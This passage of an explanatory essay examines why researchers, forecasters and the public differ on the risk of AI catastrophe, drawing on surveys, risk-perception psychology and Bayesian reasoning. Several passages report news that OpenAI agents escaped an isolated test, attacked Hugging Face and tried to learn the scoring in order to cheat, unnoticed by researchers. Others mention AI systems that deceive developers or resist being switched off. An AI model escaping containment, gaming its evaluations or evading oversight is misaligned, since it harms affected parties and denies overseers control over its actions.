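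The same release would let somebody else remove the model's safeguards and use it to attack her ministry. She and an alignment researcher in Berkeley both want to prevent a loss of control, but she means control passing to a foreign company and the researcher means control passing to the machine. The researcher may think the remedy that gives her what she wants is reckless. Neither is confused, but no single measure satisfies both.

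Cremer and Kemp would let ordinary citizens deliberate before experts choose among such measures. Existing experts would lose some influence, and the deliberation would take time, which matters a great deal if the danger is close.

### Where a view comes from and whether it is true

Most supporters of these remedies would lose less from them than other people would. That doesn't show that the remedies are mere self-interest, or that fear of extinction is just something rich people in San Francisco feel. A toothbrush salesman tells everyone to brush twice a day, and would do so even if it did no good, so his advice is poor evidence that brushing works. But brushing does work, as we know from dentists who have studied people's teeth.

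The example also shows why origins matter. We can ignore the salesman because we have better evidence. There is much less independent evidence about human extinction from AI, and a good deal of the case rests on the judgment of particular people. If they would have reached the same judgment whether or not it was true, because everyone around them believed it or their jobs depended on it, their agreement should persuade us less, though that wouldn't show the judgment is false. Transformer quotes a team of researchers who apply this worry to work on AI systems that deceive their developers. They think a small, close-knit group may over-interpret what it sees, and they ask for more rigorous studies because they take the danger seriously.

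The same caution applies to critics of the field. Crawford wrote from Microsoft, and Cremer and Kemp from Oxford and Cambridge, so if a comfortable post discredited an argument, it would discredit theirs too.

Crawford's remark also fits some people badly. In a 2023 paper, Cecil Abungu, Michelle Malonza and Sumaya Nur Adan, researchers connected with the Kenyan program ILINA, took global catastrophe from AI as their main concern. They argued on technical grounds, as an engineer in San Francisco would, that developers keep scaling up computing power and data, and that this could produce highly capable systems whose goals conflict with human values and which do serious damage worldwide.

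Abungu, Malonza and Adan added a political argument. Most work on preventing such a catastrophe dealt with the United States, China and Europe, and assumed that other countries could only stand by. They argued that countries such as India and Singapore could have real influence, partly because of how companies build and use the largest models and partly because poorer countries have often affected international rules by acting together. Their starting point may have helped them notice the assumption sooner, though anyone could have checked it.

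A defender of universality can fairly point out that these people live far from Silicon Valley and share the fears common there. A critic can answer that they may have learned those fears from the same books and fellowships as everyone else in the field. Both may be right, but it doesn't matter much, because people usually learn true things from books too. The paper does refute the idea that only affluent white men put the largest catastrophes first.

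It doesn't show that African researchers agree with one another. In 2025, Samuel Segun, Rachel Adams and colleagues proposed an African agenda for AI safety that begins with election deepfakes, lost jobs, dependence on foreign companies and the lack of computing power, much as Singh and Vale begin with weapons and call centers. They recommend an African AI safety institute and tests in more than 25 African languages. Someone could support all of this and also fear extinction. The researcher in Berkeley has a reason to want these tests too, since one in Hausa or Amharic might catch a dangerous model that behaves well in English.

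## Do probability estimates depend on who makes them?

The researcher in Berkeley and the official in Accra may also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Even experts' estimates cover almost the whole range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) notes that, of the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99 percent and LeCun puts it at practically zero.

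Two people may give different probability estimates for personal reasons. If social position affects estimates, groups in different positions should differ systematically when they answer the same question.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at the main AI conferences four times since 2016. Its best-known question asks how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, about 15 percent of those invited. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports median answers of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. Among the 1,321 people who were asked the version quoted above, the median was 5 percent, but a minority gave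 very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 percent.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the sample was 1,580 researchers, and those who got the best-known question gave a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent. Of the 1,489 who answered any version of it, 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more. In a smaller Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, more than four in ten gave at least a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

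These surveys provide less evidence about how answers vary between groups of researchers. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes, while researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. They also found that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task significantly sooner than those with a first degree from North America. In 2016, the first group expected this in about 30 years and the second in 74.

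That gap concerns when people expect powerful AI to arrive, not how dangerous they think it will be, and someone can expect it sooner but fear it less. Where someone took their first degree is also a rough guide to their social position, since a professor who studied in Beijing may now live on the same street in California as one who studied in Boston. The 2024 figures that Portfolio reports combine all respondents, so they don't show whether region or gender affected the answers.

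The wording of a question can affect estimates more than the respondent's region does. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year by which AI would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming people, the answer was 17 years away. When they named the years and asked for probabilities, the 50 percent mark was 34 years away. They also cite a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that runs forecasting tournaments, in which college graduates' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI were almost a million times lower when the question included the odds of some rare events as examples.

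To be comparable, estimates must also cover the same outcome and period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results by 2030. A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, so these figures can't be compared directly with those from AI Impacts. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects individual estimates of the chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10 percent within ten years. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, gave about 50 percent without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or slowdown. Irving may be less worried about the next decade than Hubinger is, since his 50 percent could cover a century.

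### Safety researchers and their colleagues

Field compared AI safety researchers with other people who work on AI. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 answered. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded his study. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5 instead of estimating probabilities. On the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI "are generally overstated", safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

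The gap is wide, but the safety researchers' averages apparently come from only seven people. All nine averages that Field gives for them are multiples of one seventh.

Field's explanation is that many experts haven't come across the arguments. About 63 percent of his respondents, for example, had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate the risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent (0.23²) of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

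Field also ran a small experiment. He gave each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and then asked for their ratings again. Opinions hardly changed. This is some evidence against his explanation, though people can't learn much from five minutes of reading. He collected no personal information, so we can't tell from his data whether the safety researchers differed from the others in gender, wealth or nationality.

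### Men, women and the public

In April 2025, the Pew Research Center published a comparison of AI experts and the public that also separates men from women. It surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States, whom it found among authors and speakers at AI conferences. When asked what effect AI would have on the country over the next 20 years, 56 percent of the experts expected a positive one, compared with 17 percent of the public.

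| Expect a positive effect on the United States | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 63% | 36% |
| American adults | 22% | 12% |

Women who are AI experts differ by 14 points from men in the general public and by 27 points from their male colleagues. So expertise and gender both go with different answers, and the gap between men and women is larger among experts than in the general public. Richard Barke, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Paul Slovic similarly found in 1997 that, among scientists, women saw more risk in nuclear technology than men did.

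Pew didn't ask about extinction, and optimists can still think it has a significant chance of happening. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68 percent of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that 68 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys that asked Americans about AI with different wording. In all five, more people were negative about AI than positive. In Pew's most recent survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned.

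Seismic, a nonprofit, polled about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries in 2025. Transformer reports that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Every group in this poll put existential risk last, so women's greater concern must be mostly about other things, such as jobs or their children. Like Pew, Seismic measured concern rather than probability estimates, and people can be very concerned about something they think is unlikely.

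### The white male effect

Psychologists had found this pattern with older dangers. In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported on a telephone survey in which about 1,500 Americans rated 25 hazards, including nuclear waste, smoking and household radon. White men rated every hazard as less risky than white women, nonwhite men and nonwhite women did. Nonwhite men and nonwhite women gave similar ratings, which suggests that the gap between white men and white women isn't simply biological.

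About 30 percent of the white men produced most of the effect by rating the risks extremely low. They tended to be richer, better educated, more conservative and more trusting of authorities than other people. Melissa Finucane and colleagues found the pattern again in 2000, in a survey with more nonwhite respondents, and it became known as the white male effect. Her group and Flynn's explained it mainly by social position, arguing that white men see less risk because they do more to create and manage dangerous technologies, benefit more from them and feel less vulnerable.

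The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed a rival explanation in 2007, based on a survey of about 1,800 people. They think people dismiss a danger when admitting it would threaten the activities that give them status in their group. The white men who played down the risks of guns and pollution were mainly those who favored hierarchy and individual freedom. Women with traditional views were among the most worried about the medical risks of abortion, so being male or white doesn't make someone less worried about every risk.

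If comfort makes people calm, affluent white men should worry less than others about every AI danger. That fits polls of the public but not AI safety researchers, who are mostly male and give high estimates of the risk of extinction. Kahan's account makes those estimates less surprising, because researchers whose reputations depend on the danger have a motive to think it real. They may come from the same background as engineers who have a motive to think a product safe because their reputations depend on it. Kahan's group didn't study AI researchers, so this is an extension of their theory, not a finding.

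In 2026, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues published one of the few recent tests on AI, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada. Women were more skeptical of AI than men. But men and women supported AI about equally when the researchers described a case in which it was certain to create more jobs than it destroyed. So part of the gap may come from how people feel about risk rather than from different beliefs about the odds.

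None of this shows which group judges danger better. For radon, someone could compare each group's ratings with lung cancer figures, but no such figures exist for extinction from AI.

### Starting points

People with the same evidence can still reach very different probability estimates if they started with different ones. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies a person's odds before seeing the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

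SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test and attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the article, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. An investor had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent, and a safety researcher at 20 percent. Suppose both think that news like this is five times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

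The report multiplies both people's odds by five. The investor's go from 1:99 to 5:99, or about 5 percent, and the researcher's go from 1:4 to 5:4, or about 56 percent. The gap between their probabilities therefore grows from 19 percentage points to 51, even though they read the same report and interpreted it the same way. The table continues with further pieces of equally strong evidence, each independent of the others.

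| Pieces of evidence | Investor | Safety researcher | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 19 |
| 1 | 5% | 56% | 51 |
| 2 | 20% | 86% | 66 |
| 3 | 56% | 97% | 41 |
| 4 | 86% | 99% | 13 |

The investor is always about two pieces of evidence behind the researcher. Their estimates converge only after much more evidence, and ten newspaper articles about one attack count as one piece. The two may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. According to SMARTmania, the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them so that they could cheat. If the investor thinks agents would do the same in a perfectly manageable world, the news gives him no reason to change his estimate.

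A starting estimate may sum up years of earlier evidence, so it isn't necessarily a prejudice. If the researcher got to 20 percent by studying cases that the investor has never seen, she can show him the cases. She has no such evidence to offer if she chose 20 percent because everyone at her first job said it.

### Forecasters who argued and barely moved

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to test whether argument brings people's estimates closer together. It paid experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, to estimate various risks and try to persuade one another over several months. Grace and colleagues give the median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The 88 superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent, AI experts at 3 percent, experts on nuclear and biological risks at 2 percent,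 and 15 specialists in existential risk at 4.75 percent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the differences between the groups.

The institute then chose 22 people who disagreed strongly and had them work together for eight weeks in 2023. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, and the 11 skeptics were mostly superforecasters. At the end, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither side had changed its view much. By Bayes's rule, the skeptics would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20 percent, which would take more than three pieces of evidence of the kind in the table.

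The participants also looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. They expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about 1 point.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a large fall in population or widespread misery, the concerned group put the probability at 40 percent and the skeptics put it at 30 percent. Much of the dispute was about how soon such outcomes might occur.

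| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Same | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Same | 3% |
| Existential risk specialists in the same tournament | Same | 4.75% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Skeptical group, 2023 | Same | 0.12% |

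The institute chose the concerned and skeptical groups because they disagreed, so their estimates show how far apart people can be, not what forecasters in general think.

### Position, training and self-selection

Gaps like these could have three causes, which often occur together. People's social position may affect what they fear. Their professional training may teach them to notice or overlook a danger. They may also have chosen their profession because of what they already believed.

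Self-selection alone can create a large gap in estimates. If 50 of 1,000 computer science students put the risk from AI at 30 percent and the other 950 put it at 2 percent, the average is 3.4 percent. If ten of the worried students and five of the others then go into AI safety, the average among those 15 recruits is almost 21 percent, though nobody has changed their mind or learned anything. The worried students needn't be richer, whiter or more often male than the rest for this to happen.

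A real audience shows the same effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a discussion at Harvard where the audience answered a question very close to the one from AI Impacts. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. People who spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction are not typical. SMARTmania covers an interview series in which 12 current and former employees of AI companies talk about the danger. Its organizers admit a similar bias, because they approached people through their own contacts and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

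This selection effect is weaker in the AI Impacts surveys. Grace and colleagues told people little about the subject before they agreed to take part, paid them for their time, and found that only about 10 percent had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. Selection can also work in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that people who go into AI research may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve. Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on.

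The best evidence for the influence of training is still Cohn's experience among the nuclear strategists. Training can also pass on an estimate without the reasons for it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that when 241 language models from 33 developers were asked the AI Impacts question, their median answer was 10 percent, and their answers varied much less than those of human experts. Language models have no salary or neighborhood and didn't choose their field, so they probably answer 10 percent because that figure appears in the texts they were trained on. A new recruit who reads the same few essays as everyone else in the office might pick up an estimate in much the same way.

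The effect of social position is the hardest to isolate. In Pew's data, men and women differ even among experts, so training alone doesn't explain the gap. But the women among the experts may work on different subjects from the men, such as the effects of AI on hiring, and Pew's totals don't separate the effect of subject from that of gender.

A better study would survey students in several countries before they chose careers and again five years later. If the future safety researchers were already the most worried, the cause would be self-selection. If they became worried only after joining the field, the cause would be their training or what they learned there. If men and women, or students in Lagos and London, started with the same opinions and took the same courses but still differed, social position would be the most likely explanation. Researchers would still need to check whose estimates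 were right.

### Who has been right about AI progress

Nobody would be left to score a forecast of extinction that came true. The investor's estimate implies a 99 percent chance that humanity survives to 2100, and the researcher's implies 80 percent. If humanity does survive, the likelihood ratio will favor the investor by only about 1.2, and that evidence will come too late to help anyone decide what to do about the risk.

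Forecasts of AI progress are easier to score, and most people who made them were too cautious. In a September 2025 report, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by then. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the specialists 24.6 percent.

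So the specialists, who also gave higher estimates of extinction, were less wrong about AI. This is some evidence in their favor, but it is limited. The four results aren't independent, because the same burst of progress contributed to all of them. Across all the resolved questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found little relation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

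AI researchers outside the tournament also underestimated progress. In 2016 they expected a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date moved to 2047 by 2023 and to 2042 by the end of 2024, as Portfolio reports. Forecasters with a good sense of the pace would have moved their dates later about as often as earlier. In 2023 respondents to Grace's survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics manuscripts by an AI model. Mathematicians still have to check many of them, but the researchers seem to have misjudged which would come first.

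The institute now runs a standing panel that collects predictions from experts, experienced forecasters and the public, and later scores them. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of the forecasts. For instance, the experts predicted that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American working hours by 2030, while the public predicted 10 percent. The typical expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. These executives profit from high expectations, but they also see new systems before anyone else. The scores should show in a few years which of these mattered more.

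Knowing who was right about the speed of AI progress would settle only part of the disagreement. Suppose the investor's 1 percent comes from a 50 percent chance that superintelligence arrives this century and a 2 percent chance that it then causes a catastrophe. The researcher's 20 percent comes from 80 percent and 25 percent. If superintelligence arrives next year, the investor was badly wrong about timing, but his estimate only doubles to 2 percent, while hers rises to 25 percent. To learn who is right about the danger, we would need forecasts about how AI systems behave and whether people can stop them.

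In Field's survey, 35 percent of the experts agreed that people can always turn off AI systems that misbehave, and the safety researchers disagreed most strongly. During the attack on Hugging Face, the OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know what their agents were doing, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article. They couldn't stop an attack they hadn't noticed, so the event favors the safety researchers' view. But the safety researchers had rated a general statement, not predicted a specific event. A specific forecast, such as how many AI companies would report an escape from a test within a year, would have been much better evidence.

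All these comparisons are between professions, or between specialists and good forecasters. Nobody seems to have published scores for AI forecasts by gender, nationality or class, although a panel that already scores its members could do so if it recorded these traits and had enough people in each group. If its members from Kenya predicted the spread of AI in African call centers better than its members from California did, that would be good evidence of an advantage in forecasting that topic, but very weak evidence about which group to believe about extinction.
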